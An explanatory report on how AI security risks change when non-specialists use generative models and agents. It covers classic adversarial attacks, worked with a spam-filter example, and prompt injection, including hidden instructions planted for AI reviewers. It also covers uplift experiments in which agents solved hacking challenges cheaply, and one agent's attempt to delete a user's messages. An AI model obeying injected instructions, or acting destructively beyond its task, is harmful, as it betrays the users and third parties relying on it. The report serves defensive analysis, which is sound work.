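# How the security risks of AI change when non-specialists can use it

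## How machine learning was used and attacked before generative AI

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of having a programmer write it. Until about 2022, most machine learning ran in the background, in spam filters, fraud detectors and network monitors that specialists built and maintained. Generative models, which produce text, code, images, sound or video on request, have since given far more general capabilities to non-specialists, meaning people without professional training in machine learning or computer security. A non-specialist may now attack systems, build software that others attack, or be the user whom an attack reaches. Judging how much this changes the risks requires some knowledge of the older systems and their attackers.

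A model is what comes out of the learning process: a set of numbers, its parameters, plus a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training is the stage at which an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit the examples. Inference is the use of the finished model on new inputs. (Security researchers also use "inference" for attacks that work out facts about the training data, an unlucky overlap.)

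A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want, what they can reach and what they can do. The attack surface is every point where an attacker can feed something into the system or take something out. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the stage they target and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker with full knowledge of the model has "white-box" access, while one who can only submit inputs and observe the outputs has "black-box" access. Most outsiders have black-box access at best.

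### A spam filter as a confined deployment

A confined deployment is machine learning that does one fixed task inside a system run by specialists, with limited inputs and outputs. A spam filter, for example, labels each message as spam or not, and a mail provider's technical staff run it. An outsider can reach the filter by sending a message. If the staff retrain the filter on incoming mail, that message may also end up in the training data.

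A simple machine-learning spam filter stores a weight for every word. It adds up the weights of the words in a message, counting repeats, and blocks the message if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose training has given "free" a weight of 2.0, "winner" 1.5, "meeting" −1.0 and every other word 0, and the threshold is 2.5.

| Words in the message | Score | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| free, winner | 2.0 + 1.5 = 3.5 | blocked |
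| free, winner, meeting | 3.5 − 1.0 = 2.5 | blocked |
| free, winner, meeting, meeting | 3.5 − 2.0 = 1.5 | delivered |

Adding "meeting" once is not enough, because the score of 2.5 still meets the spam threshold. Adding it twice gets the advertisement through. The recipient reads the same pitch with two extra words, and the spammer has not broken into anything or altered the filter. The harm is small, since one unwanted message reaches one inbox. The filter can't leak a document or send a payment, because it only classifies mail.

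In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few chosen changes to a message could fool spam filters that add up weights, while leaving the text readable. Matsumoto and colleagues had already used the same general idea against identity checks, which they fooled with fake fingerprints made from plastic-like materials.

### The four classic attacks

Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the field that grew out of this work, settled on four main types of attack: evasion, poisoning, model extraction and inference about training data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) still lists all four among the main threats.

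Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model misjudges it, as the extra "meetings" do. A spammer who knows the weights picks the word with the most negative weight. A neural network has no single weight for each part of the input, so the attacker computes a gradient, which measures how the output would shift if each part of the input changed slightly. For the spam filter, the gradient of the score is the list of weights. In 2013 two research groups independently used gradients to find small changes that flip a model's decision, and in images such changes can be too faint for a person to notice. Later researchers used physical objects, fooling face recognition with printed glasses frames and a road-sign classifier with stickers.

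The gradient method requires white-box access and someone who can program the optimisation. Attackers without that access can send many trial inputs and observe the verdicts, which typically takes under 1,000 queries with recent methods, according to Vassilev and colleagues. They can also train a substitute model, find inputs that fool it, and hope those inputs fool the target too. In 2004, John Graham-Cumming described attacking a spam filter this way, training a second filter on the first one's responses and using it to find words that got spam through. An attacker can slightly change any pixel in a photograph, but changes to security data are more constrained because, for example, altered malware still has to run.

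Poisoning happens during training. If the operator retrains the example filter every week on mail that users have reported as spam, a spammer who fills junk mail with the word "meeting" might push that word's weight from minus 1.0 up to 1.5. A legitimate message that mentions two meetings would then score 3.0 and would be blocked. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues did much the same to a real filter, SpamBayes, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They made it useless while controlling only 1% of the training messages, and they could also stop a chosen victim from receiving a particular email.

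Kearns and Li proved that, in general, a learner that must keep its error rate below ε can tolerate only a fraction ε/(1+ε) of malicious training data. For an error rate of 5%, that fraction is a little under 4.8%.

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, calculated how many data points an attacker needs to gradually shift what a detector accepts. Their toy detector draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of past network traffic and flags whatever falls outside it. At each retraining, it recomputes the average to include any new traffic it accepted. An attacker who wants a forbidden point to pass as normal sends traffic at the edge of the sphere nearest that point, so that retraining moves the sphere towards it. If the initial average came from N honest data points, moving the sphere by D times its radius takes at least N(e^D − 1) attack points.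 With 1,000 honest points, that is about 1,700 attack points for one radius and about 19,000 for three. The calculation assumes conditions that favour the attacker, who knows the algorithm and its current state and faces no further honest traffic.

An attacker can poison a model crudely with little more than a large volume of bad data, but precise poisoning requires knowing how the operator trains the model. The obstacle in both cases is access to the training data, which the operator controls in a confined deployment.

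Model extraction copies a model by querying it. If the example filter reported its scores, an attacker could send the single word "free", read its weight of 2.0 from the score, and work through the dictionary at one query per word. If the filter reports only its verdicts, the attacker learns less. The word "free" gets through and "free free" does not, so these two verdicts show that the weight of "free" is between half the threshold and the full threshold. The attacker can't learn the true scale of the weights from verdicts, because doubling every weight and the threshold would leave every verdict unchanged, but a copy only needs to behave the same way to be useful to the attacker.

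Tramèr and colleagues carried out the first model thefts against commercial online prediction services, which answered queries from any customer. Neural networks are harder to copy than word lists, and the methods that Vassilev and colleagues describe all require specialist skills. They include solving for the parameters algebraically, training a second model to choose the most informative queries, and measuring a chip's electromagnetic emissions. Attackers often steal a model mainly to prepare for other attacks, because they can run white-box attacks on a good copy for as long as they like.

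The last family of attacks infers facts about the training data. The most common version, membership inference, tests whether a particular record was in the training set. If the model was trained on patients with a rare disease, confirming that someone's record was included breaches their privacy. The simplest method uses the fact that training lowers the model's error on the examples it uses, so an unusually small error on a record suggests that the record was among them. Other versions reconstruct typical training examples or estimate what share of the records have some sensitive attribute. Even the toy filter could leak in this way, because a weight on an unusual surname would show that the name had appeared in somebody's mail. The attacker usually needs query access, preferably with the model's confidence scores, and a fair knowledge of statistics. One well-known technique involves training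 thousands of imitation models for comparison.

### What attackers did in practice

Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning from 2021 to July 2024. Real attackers seem to have made little use of this research. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers used simple tactics to get past machine learning, and that security staff had therefore not prioritised defences against sophisticated ones.

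Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no case that involved gradients. That is weak evidence by itself, since successful evasions may go unreported. They then asked a security company for data from its working detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. In July 2022 the detector had been unsure about some 9,000 samples (the NIST taxonomy gives 4,600). Most were unlike anything in the training data. Among the rest, the researchers picked out 100 evasive pages, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images, using decades-old tricks that still worked. The researchers ended a conference talk with "We cannot prove it (yet)" on the question of whether real attackers compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting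 network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such detection, though it relies on the earlier work rather than a new search.

This is partly because the models were confined within larger systems. Facebook's spam detection, which Apruzzese and colleagues also describe, stacked several layers of checks, some of which used no machine learning. The first layers blocked attacks at scale, including the repeated probing that black-box methods depend on. Few events reached the deep neural networks at the bottom. The verdict was delayed and drew on several layers, so an attacker could not easily tell which change had affected it.

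Researchers tended to measure the effort behind an attack by the number of queries it took, but a criminal would probably care more about the hours. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, but the third-placed team submitted first and the winners submitted last. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

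Many people who attacked machine learning systems before generative AI had no technical background. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks that several US states used for unemployment benefits. People wore masks, held up pictures or video of somebody else, or used deepfakes. US prosecutors later said a New Jersey man had used wigs to help get fake driving licences past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million benefits fraud.

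### What practitioners knew

The people running these systems were specialists, but rarely in machine learning security. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a Microsoft paper that shares its title with the NIST taxonomy. In each organisation, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security. Only five organisations claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the tools to secure their models. One security analyst was mainly worried about targeted phishing and malware, and said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic".

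Many thought someone else was handling the problem. Security analysts often assumed that well-known machine learning libraries from large companies had already been tested against such attacks. Ten of the organisations rented their machine learning as an online service, and some respondents expected the provider to handle robustness. The sample leaned towards security-conscious fields such as finance and healthcare and left out startups, so organisations in general were probably less prepared. Other interview studies had similar findings. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites one by Boenisch and colleagues in which 72 participants showed low awareness of security and privacy threats because they put making the product work first. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) cites another, by Bieringer and colleagues, in which 15 interviews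 produced evidence of real attacks, all rudimentary.

Kumar and colleagues also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most. Poisoning came first with 10 votes and model theft second with 6. Adversarial examples, the small input changes central to much evasion research, got 2. (The published votes add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, so one figure is slightly off.) The researchers suspected that poisoning came first because of the fame of a single case, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which a financial technology company brought up unprompted.

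### Tay, a learning system open to the public

In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that talked with anyone who wrote to it and was updated in real time from those conversations. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), an article from the security firm NCC Group, recounts that users fed Tay so much malicious material that it began sending malicious replies to people who had not provoked it. Microsoft took it down after less than 24 hours.

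Under the taxonomy, this was poisoning. Barreno and colleagues had warned about the design ten years earlier, writing that a system that keeps learning while in use gives an adversary the chance to shape what it becomes. Gmail's spam filter also kept learning in use, and at about the time of Tay, attackers sent it millions of emails to try to retrain it in their favour. That attack required infrastructure, while corrupting Tay required only a Twitter account. Specialists built and ran Tay, but the public could write whatever it liked as input and the output was free text in public view, so Tay lacked two of the limits that define a confined deployment. The damage stayed modest mainly because Tay could only post messages.

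### Generative models, agents, tools and open weights

Vassilev and colleagues call the filters and detectors described so far predictive AI, and as of March 2025 they judged that such systems still made up most industrial use. A generative model produces text, code, images, sound or video in response to a request, called a prompt. The best-known kind, the large language model, works with text. Its developers first train it on huge amounts of writing, typically by having it fill in missing parts, and then train it further to respond usefully to requests. The user sets a generative model's task in the prompt, so the same model can translate a letter or write a program, whereas the builder of a spam filter fixes its task in advance.

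An agent is a generative model connected to tools so it can take a series of actions towards a goal. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one for reading mail, running code or opening a web page. The model outputs a request to use a tool, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model as new input. This cycle repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it.

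Anyone can download the trained parameters, also called weights, of an open-weight model and run the model on their own computers. Developers of other models keep the parameters on their own servers, and users reach those models through a website, an app or a programming interface.

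## What changes when anyone can use a model

The staff who run a spam filter know who operates the model, what task it does, where its instructions come from and what happens to its output. Staff who run generative models or agents are less sure of each of these things.

### Who has access

The designers of a confined deployment assume that trained staff will operate the model and that outsiders can reach it only through a narrow input. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes AI's move from a niche tool to a general-purpose one that anyone can use by saying what they want in ordinary language.

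When anyone can use a model, the company that provides it may have to defend against its own customers. People with a spam filter on their mailbox want it to work, but an AI company's customer may want something the company has trained its model to refuse, such as a phishing email. Rescorla treats these malicious users separately from outsiders who plant malicious data for a model to read. When outsiders do this, the customer is usually the victim.

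The price of using a model keeps few people out. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, at $0.75 per million input tokens (word fragments). At that rate, giving the model 2,000 words to read about each of 1,000 people costs around $2, plus a charge for its output. Scammers used to choose between sending everybody the same crude message and spending hours on a message for one victim. Zhang and colleagues argue that cheap generation weakens that trade-off.

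People can also run open-weight models without an operator overseeing their use. A company that hosts a model can log requests, filter them and close accounts. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing, which Rescorla calls relatively straightforward with current models. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. The downloader must supply the computing power, however, and the best open models have historically trailed the best closed ones by about six months to a year.

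### How many tasks one model can do

The builders of a confined system choose its task, so they can list most of its failures in advance. A weapons detector, for example, returns "weapon" or "non-weapon", so its builders know it can either miss a weapon or flag something harmless.

Nobody can list everything a general model can do. Rescorla points out that models can do many things their developers never specifically tuned them for. He expects existing models to manage many new tasks once somebody supplies the technical means and some directions. A company may therefore release a model with abilities it has not catalogued.

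Harmful requests look like legitimate ones. Writing a convincing email from a bank is the same task whether the user works for the bank or is impersonating it. Finding flaws in code helps programmers fix them and intruders exploit them. Rescorla cites a report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that Anthropic's Mythos model found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. An AI company that wants to allow legitimate uses and block harmful ones has to guess the user's intent from free-form text.

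Testing also gives less assurance. The toy spam filter scores "free, winner" at 3.5 every time, but a generative model can give different outputs for the same input, as Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* explains, and its performance varies between languages and dialects. So a model that refused a request in testing may comply on another attempt.

### Instructions and data in the same text

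The operator of a spam filter can assume that a message is only data, because the filter's instructions are in its program and weights, where a sender can't reach them. If a message says "mark this as legitimate", those words add nothing to its score because their weights are zero, and the filter can't obey them.

A language model receives the user's request and the material to work on as a single stream of text. Developers put markers between the two, but Rescorla reports that these do not reliably stop the model from confusing them. Anyone who writes a web page, document or email that a model reads can therefore try to give it orders, an attack called prompt injection. In 2025 a researcher found 18 papers on a preprint site with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to be favourable, though it is unclear how well this worked.

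Prompt injection requires much less technical skill than gradient-based evasion. Elham Arshad, a cybersecurity specialist on InfoQ's *Virtual panel*, says manipulating a model through its prompt often takes only cleverly written text.

### Outputs that become actions

In a confined deployment, the model outputs a label, and specialists have decided beforehand what happens for each label. For example, email labeled as spam goes to the junk folder. An agent can instead output a tool call, where the model chooses which tool to use and how.

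Rescorla argues that a harmful tool call and a false answer are essentially the same failure, an incorrect output, and differ in where the output goes. A mistaken tool call can take effect before anyone has seen it, while a false answer on a screen has no effect until somebody believes it. He mentions a Meta employee working on AI safety and alignment whose agent tried to delete all her messages, with no attacker involved.

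It is also easy to give an agent more power. Each tool comes with a written description that the model can read, so people can add tools without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues argue that defences designed for systems that take an input and return an output do not fully transfer to agents. For instance, a filter that looks for abusive language would not flag a polite email that sends a contract to the wrong person.

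### A spam filter and a mail assistant compared

The four changes come together in an assistant that reads and sends a person's mail.

| | Spam filter | Mail assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | The mail provider's technical staff | The mailbox's owner, through a model that an AI company usually hosts |
| Inputs | Incoming messages and spam reports | The owner's requests, incoming messages, attachments and any web pages it opens |
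| Outputs | "Spam" or "not spam" | Free text and actions, such as sending, forwarding or deleting mail |
| Credentials held | None that let it act as the user | Permission to read the mailbox and send as the owner, perhaps with access to a calendar and files |
| Likely attacker | A spammer who adjusts the wording of messages | Anyone who can get text in front of the assistant, including by email |
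| Worst result | Unwanted mail arrives, or wanted mail disappears into the junk folder | A stranger obtains private mail, takes over other accounts through password-reset messages, or deceives the owner's contacts |

OpenAI launched a product much like this in September 2026. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) describes dots as always-on agents, each with its own computer, that work across the apps a user connects. According to *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026), a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps and reads the connected ones in the background, looking for ways to help. One early tester's dot found a forgotten invoice, prepared it, and sent it after he approved.

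Background reading matters for security because the model may read a stranger's email that the owner never asked about. OpenAI limits this mode to read-only tools and requires a dot's actions to pass a separate check, so an attacker would also have to get past those controls to cause the worst results in the table.

### Attackers, builders and users

The harm tends to fall on different people depending on whether the non-specialist is an attacker, a builder or a user.

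The attacker intends to harm somebody else. The main uncertainty is whether a model can supply the skill the attacker lacks. Researchers measure this as uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. If an AI company hosts the model, the company sees the attacker's requests and has a chance to refuse them.

People who build applications with a model usually intend no harm. Suppose the owner of a small clinic makes a booking page with an app builder, a service that turns a plain-language description into a working, hosted application. Patients can book, so the page seems to work, but the owner cannot tell that any visitor can also read everyone else's appointments. The harm falls on the patients, who never chose the tool. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not help here, because the owner's request was reasonable. The flaw is equally easy for beginners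 and skilled attackers to exploit.

For users who never write or commission software, the risk comes from the access they give an assistant and the trust they place in it. Microsoft warns that users may assume safeguards exist where they do not, or mistake an answer for expert judgment. Rescorla notes that people have trouble giving precise instructions even in programming and law, so a non-expert's quick request leaves a lot of room for error. The user is often the first victim, but an agent with access to an employer's files can expose many other people.

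The clinic's owner could easily be both a builder and a user. A safer app-building tool would protect the patients' bookings, but it wouldn't stop an assistant from forwarding the clinic's mail to a stranger.

### A simple model of expected harm

A rough estimate of the harm from attackers multiplies four factors:

expected harm = attackers × attempts each × chance of success × harm per success

The numbers below are invented.

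| Group | Attackers | Attempts each | Chance of success | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled | 1,000 | 10 | 5% | 500 |
| Unskilled | 100,000 | 10 | 1% | 10,000 |

Each unskilled attempt is only a fifth as likely to work, but the unskilled group makes 100 times as many attempts, so it succeeds 20 times as often in total. Its success rate per attempt would have to fall from 1% to 0.05% before the two groups had the same number of successes.

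The group with more successes doesn't always do more damage, though. If a skilled success costs the victim $100,000 and an unskilled one $1,000 (also invented figures), the skilled group does $50 million of damage and the unskilled group $10 million. The larger, unskilled group does more damage only if a skilled success costs less than 20 times as much as an unskilled one.

Wider access mainly raises the number of attackers, and automation raises the number of attempts. Uplift and insecure apps both raise the chance of success, but insecure apps raise it for every attacker at once. Agents that hold credentials raise the harm per success. A forecast based only on how much a chatbot teaches a beginner therefore covers just one of these four factors.

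The model does not account for repeat successes against the same target, which probably do less damage than the first. If S successes land at random on V weakly protected targets, they produce about V(1 − e^(−S/V)) distinct victims. With 5,000 such targets, the skilled group's 500 successes reach about 480 victims and the unskilled group's 10,000 reach about 4,300. The ratio between the groups is therefore about 9 when counting victims, down from 20 when counting successes.

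Thousands of beginners using the same model or tool may leave similar traces, so that one new detection rule stops many of them at once. But a large volume of crude attacks could also keep defenders busy while a skilled intruder works unnoticed. The 1% chance of success will change as defenders fix what attackers exploit and attackers change their methods. Some of the 100,000 would have attacked without AI, so only the additional harm counts as an effect of AI.

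Microsoft objects to ranking risks by impact times likelihood in very large systems, because even rare failures happen often at that scale. Rescorla cites a report that OpenAI was handling over 2 billion queries a day in 2025. At that volume, a failure that happens once in a million interactions would happen over 2,000 times a day. Microsoft would set priority by severity and use likelihood to decide how to respond, with human review for rare, severe failures and automated controls for frequent ones. The objection doesn't apply if the calculation includes the number of attempts, as the formula above does. The stronger reason for caution is that an average harm per success can hide a few catastrophic cases.

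### How many people use these systems

Chat assistants have by far the largest audience. OpenAI's ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). More than 100 million accounts were paying. By then, OpenAI was extending Dots from its more expensive plans to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide.

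Coding agents have far fewer users, but a growing share of them are not developers. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that Codex, its coding agent, had more than 5 million weekly users in June. About 20% of them, or roughly a million, were knowledge workers rather than developers, and this group was growing more than three times as fast as developers were. Between August 2025 and early June 2026, weekly non-developer users grew 137-fold among individuals and 189-fold in organisations. Growth that large generally means the starting number was tiny, and Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) noted that the number of individual users was still small.

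Some Codex users hand over substantial work. Axios reported that 25.6% of a small sample of individual users had delegated at least one task that a model estimated would take an experienced person more than eight hours. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that 26.6% of users ran skills, which are shared instructions for complex workflows, and that more than 10% managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. People who delegate this much are unlikely to read every step.

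People who build apps are harder to count. In 2026 OpenAI added hosted web apps to Codex, along with plugins that connect it to 62 business applications, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is turning Codex from a coding tool into an enterprise work platform*. The user totals do not separate people who publish apps from people who make spreadsheets, so they give little indication of how many non-specialists build apps. The share of knowledge workers may also understate the number of non-specialists, since many professional developers have no training in security.

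All these figures come from OpenAI, which sells the products, and they leave out its competitors. They do show that agents were spreading beyond specialists while their makers were still working on the safeguards. In March, Codex's lead, Sottiaux, told Fortune (2026) that coding agents could reach billions of people if the company properly sandboxed them (limited what they can access) and made them safe for non-technical users.

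### Ordinary software security, or a new problem?

Some practitioners see mostly familiar threats at a larger scale. Vijay Dilwale, a security consultant on the InfoQ panel, argues that AI has changed the economics of deception but not the basic idea. Attackers can now produce thousands of personalised messages, test them and adjust them almost immediately. Igor Maljkovic, a researcher on the same panel, says the core logic of security still holds, though he also thinks AI adds new ways to fail. Many of the risks Rescorla describes are ordinary too. A company that hosts a model, like any online service, can suffer a data breach or misuse customers' data.

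Narajala and Narayan (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, make the opposite case. They argue that existing security frameworks treat an agent as a conventional application with a language model inside, and so miss what happens when a system plans, remembers and acts. The nine threats they list include planting a false statement in an agent's long-term memory, which could influence decisions much later, and steering the agent through steps that each look safe but together get around a safeguard. Their evidence is mainly a literature review, theoretical analysis and consultation with seven experts, without extensive testing on live systems. They also map the threats onto STRIDE, an established checklist of software threats such as spoofing and tampering, which suggests only a partial break with older practice.

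The risk depends heavily on whether a flaw can be reliably fixed. Older software, like language models, can treat data as commands, as when a database runs text that a visitor typed into a web form. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately. Rescorla reports no equally robust defence against prompt injection, and some reason to think that current language models may not allow one. He recommends assuming that the model is malicious and limiting what it can do.

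The methods for limiting the risk are mostly old. Microsoft, which describes the dangers as "familiar risks in unfamiliar forms", recommends human approval for risky actions, lists of permitted connections, and least privilege, the rule that a program or person gets only the access the task needs. System administrators applied that rule long before language models existed. It is harder to apply to a mail assistant, which is useful largely because of its access, and the person deciding how much access to grant may never have heard of the rule.

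Dilwale's view fits the non-specialist attacker fairly well, since a better-written phishing email is still the same kind of attack. It also fits the builder, whose booking page probably has the same sort of security flaw that professional programmers have left in websites for decades. The argument that the problem is new is strongest for the user of an agent, who can lose a mailbox because of a stranger's email that the user never opened.

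## Whether AI enables novices to carry out attacks: the experiments

The last section's estimate of expected harm used an invented 1% chance of success for unskilled attackers. Several research groups have tried to measure how much AI changes the real chance, mostly by giving people hacking exercises and comparing those who have AI with those who don't.

In these experiments, uplift is the success rate with AI minus the success rate without it. If 30% of novices finish an exercise unaided and 48% finish it with a model's help, the uplift is 18 percentage points. Researchers also use the word loosely for any gain in performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main term because the word alone does not specify the study's design, the quantity estimated or the direction of the effect.

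The better experiments assign AI access at random. If participants choose whether to use AI, those who do may be more motivated or experienced, and the difference in performance between the groups will partly reflect that.

### Why an 18-point uplift can be statistically insignificant

Suppose 50 novices try an exercise with AI and 24 of them finish (48%), while 15 of another 50 finish without it (30%). Another 100 novices would give a somewhat different gap by luck alone. The standard error measures how much the gap typically varies from one such sample to the next:

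standard error = √(0.48 × 0.52 / 50 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 50) ≈ 0.096, or 9.6 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed gap, so here it runs from about −1 to 37 points. Because the interval includes zero, the result is statistically insignificant by the usual convention. But the data are also compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate, so they don't show that AI made no difference. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to 9–27 points. A trial would need a little over 110 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true uplift as large as the observed gap.

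How often chance alone would produce a gap of a given size also depends on the completion rate without AI. If nobody had finished without AI and 9 of 50 had finished with it, the gap would again be 18 points, but chance alone would produce a gap that large only about three times in a thousand.

### RAND's trial with chatbots

The 18-point figure comes from a randomised trial that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned from the research organisation RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted security challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Only half the participants could use AI. The models included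 OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Participants worked on three attack chains, each a series of linked tasks that make up a complete attack. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants, some of whom had a background in security. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

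The uplift estimates for completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant. Splitting 157 people by AI access and again by two skill levels leaves an average of 39 per group, well short of the roughly 110 in the example above. The 13-point difference in uplift between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it combines the sampling error of all four groups. Aguirre and colleagues therefore call the evidence of higher uplift among novices limited.

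Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. It did not help them equally at every later step. Help at the start can do little for the final success rate if a later step stops nearly everyone, as these invented figures for a chain of two stages show:

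| | Pass the opening stage | Of those, pass the hard stage | Finish the chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| AI helps only with the opening stage | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| AI helps only with the hard stage | 40% | 50% | 20% |

An uplift of 40 points at the opening stage becomes 2 points over the whole chain. For the same reason, a model that gets people past the hard stage could suddenly raise the number of successful attacks. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that researchers focus on measuring such bottlenecks.

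Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were not statistically significant either. AI may have helped some weaker novices finish who otherwise would not have, and if they were slow, the true gain in speed for any given person is larger than these figures.

Refusals also seriously slowed about one in five AI users. Half the participants with AI access had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured what people could do with models that sometimes refused requests, as they do for an AI company's customers.

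### RAND's retest with an agent

RAND published the trial on May 28, 2026. Less than a month later, it published a retest that made the trial's main finding out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the model use for all of them cost less than $20 in total. In the trial, people had struggled with the harder challenges for up to eight hours, even with a chatbot to help.

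The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge. They otherwise stepped in only a little, to work around processes that had hung.

A person using a chatbot has to describe the target, run the suggested commands, paste error messages back into the chat and notice when the advice is wrong. An agent runs the commands itself, reads the errors and tries something else, so the attack no longer stops when a novice can't interpret an error. The hard stage in the table may have been hard mainly because a person had to do it.

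The retest also used newer models, so RAND's two studies cannot separate the effect of the models from that of the new way of using them.

No novices took part in the retest. Researchers ran the agent and inferred that an unskilled person could do the same. That is reasonable given how little the researchers contributed, but in a trial, some novices might still give up at the installation or fail to notice that a process has hung. Sperisen and colleagues accept that installing Claude Code could daunt some non-technical users, but they expect that obstacle to shrink quickly, partly because chatbots can explain the steps.

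The bigger gap between the retest and a real attack is that nobody was defending the systems. The challenges were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player proves success by retrieving hidden text from a deliberately vulnerable system. A company may have staff or software that notices an intruder and shuts off access. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, although such tests cost more and their results depend on how good the defenders are. They also point out that tests of attack alone don't measure how AI helps defenders. The report's title is broader than their claim about the real world, which is that unskilled novices can probably exploit many unpatched systems now or very soon.

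The retest's costs need a small caveat because, in at least one run, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved it time and money compared with starting from scratch. Outside a laboratory, the same behaviour would make a half-repaired system cheaper to attack again and make it harder to work out who had done what.

### When the person is the bottleneck

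*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison between people using AI and agents working alone. For a 24-hour university hacking competition, the researchers wrote 17 new challenges with a security firm's help, so that no model could have seen the answers. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and received an AI assistant that recorded their conversations. The researchers also ran four kinds of agent software on the same challenges, each with three Claude models.

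The best agent scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place, at a cost of $96.32. The human players often got worse results from their assistants because they wrote vague requests or left out details the model needed. Over time, many stopped working through problems with the assistant and handed it whole tasks. Less experienced players tended to repeat a request, hoping for a better answer. But a few with little or no security knowledge used the assistant to learn concepts as they went, and solved challenges they couldn't have solved without it.

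All four kinds of agent did similarly badly with the weaker models, so agent software did not make up for a weak model. This suggests that RAND's retest benefited from both of its changes.

Tang and colleagues also found that skill with AI partly made up for a lack of security skill. Players who rated low on security but high on AI got competitive scores, while players with intermediate security knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. If this holds generally, years of security training are becoming a worse predictor of who can carry out an attack.

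The evidence for it is thin, however. The researchers measured AI expertise by how many security challenges people said they had solved with AI, so anyone with a high AI score had necessarily practised on security problems. Dividing 41 people into four levels of each skill leaves an average of fewer than three per combination. Most were computing students, including many of those the study counts as having no expertise, and the highest scorers still had strong security knowledge.

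NeuroGrid, a much larger competition, had a similar result. It ran for 72 hours on the training platform Hack The Box, with 36 challenges at four levels of difficulty. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of the 120 active teams using AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 active human-only teams. The AI teams' advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams.

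With samples of that size, the 95% interval around the 27-point gap runs from roughly 18 to 36 points, so luck is not a plausible explanation. But teams entered as AI teams or human teams rather than being assigned at random, and a team that connects an agent to a competition platform is probably more committed than one that signs up and tries one puzzle. RAND's trial had a sound design but too few people.

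### What AI adds for people who can already hack

Penetration testers attack computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. Their work is more open-ended than a capture-the-flag exercise because nobody tells them which flaw to look for or when they have finished.

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people and matched them in 20 pairs, mainly by experience of penetration testing. They then randomly chose one person in each pair to use AI. Matching makes a small sample more informative because the two groups start with similar skills. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a network in which only the outer section was reachable from outside. The AI group used Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The researchers chose this model partly because it seldom interrupted authorised testing with safety refusals.

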